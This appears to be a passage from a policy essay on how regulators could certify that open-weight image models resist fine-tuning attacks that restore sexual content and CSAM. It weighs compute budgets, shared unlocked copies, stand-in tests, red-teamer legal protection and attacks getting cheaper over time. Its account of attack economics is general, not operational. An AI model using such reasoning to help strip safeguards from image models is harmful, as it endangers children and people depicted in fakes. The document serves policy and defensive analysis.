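If no safeguard is perfect and a token one is worthless, the obvious compromise is to require that a safeguard take a certain amount of effort to defeat. AlgorithmWatch's "considerable effort" is such a standard, though it doesn't include a number. Bogen and colleagues expect something similar in privacy law, where a company would have to show reasonable effort and testers would judge the result by how hard the suppressed information was to extract. Creţu and colleagues' formula for how long an attack takes could provide the numbers, but they offer it as a definition of security, not a legal standard, and let the developer set the limit.

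A regulator or standards body would have to set the fine-tuning budget that a model must withstand, because a law can't leave that limit to the company it regulates. Besides hours of processor time, the rule would have to specify how many training pictures the tester may use, how skilled the tester is, how often the tester must succeed for the model to fail, and whether the tester may start with add-ons that other people have made.

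Suppose unlocking a model takes 1,000 processor-hours. Only one person has to do it, and a teenager without the resources could use the unlocked version. The average celebrity model on Civitai had about 430 downloads. If that many people used the unlocked version, it would have taken a little over two processor-hours per user. Creţu and colleagues expect CSAM offenders to share the burden in much this way.

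Creţu and colleagues suggest a different standard for open weights, in which the budget depends on the computation needed to train the model from scratch. That would be about 480 processor-hours for their own small models and hundreds of times as much for Stable Diffusion 2.0. A higher budget seems fair for a model that is more useful to an attacker, but no published image defence comes close to even the lower figure. The longest test of one lasted about eight minutes, converted at the rate used earlier. A budget high enough to protect people would therefore ban nearly every open image model. If regulators instead lowered it to a level that developers have shown they can meet, passing would show almost nothing about a model's resistance to attack.

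A third option, based on the idea of marginal risk, is for the regulator to require that a new model be no easier to misuse than the models already available. As long as people can still download the first Stable Diffusion, this requirement is weak unless the comparison also covers image quality. Someone would then have to decide how much worse a more convincing fake is.

Testing is simpler for adult sexual content than for CSAM because in many countries a laboratory can lawfully generate nude pictures of adults who don't exist. It could fine-tune a released model and measure how long the ability takes to return. For CSAM, a regulator could borrow Thorn's rule for its testers and presume that a model which can draw both children and nude adults can combine them. This test would be lawful to run and easy to understand, but most general models would fail it unless they had lost the ability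 to draw one of the two subjects.

Harmless stand-ins work less well for certification than for research. A safeguard trained to resist the return of nudity does nothing to prevent images of a child wearing glasses, so testing the released model with glasses would measure nothing useful. The developer would have to submit a second copy of the model, protected against glasses instead. The certificate would then cover the method rather than the released model, and the regulator would have to assume that the method worked as well on the real target. A developer that knew the stand-in beforehand could also tune the method to pass.

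Independent testers would also need legal protection. The researcher Renée DiResta says in the same discussion with Redmiles that "I was red teaming" is not in itself a legal defence. Redmiles adds that red teaming varies in quality, and that developers her team interviewed were vague about which threats their safeguards addressed. A rule that required only "testing" would let each developer choose a convenient threat to test against.

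Any number the regulator chose would also become outdated. If the price of computing halved every two years, an attack that cost $10,000 at release would cost $1,250 six years later, even with no improvement in the method. People also improve the methods, which lowers the cost further. Skill is an even less stable barrier. Redmiles found that communities making sexual content teach newcomers and compress large models to fit on home computers, and DiResta notes that a coding assistant will now explain how to set up an open model.

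With a hosted service, a regulator can repeat the test each year and order repairs. An open-weight model keeps the safeguards it had on the day of release, and if the attack later becomes easy, people will still have the certified copies. The regulator could add a safety margin to cover the years the model will be in use, but nobody has good figures for how quickly attacks on image safeguards get easier.

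A law could require developers to measure and disclose the cost of restoring prohibited content, rather than set a required figure itself. Before release, the developer would have an outside laboratory fine-tune the model until it produced the content or a lawful equivalent, then publish the cost but not the method. Since every developer would have to do this, candid ones would no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors that disclosed nothing. The requirement would also begin to produce the figures a regulator would need to set a budget, though the expense would be harder for small laboratories and universities to bear than for large companies.
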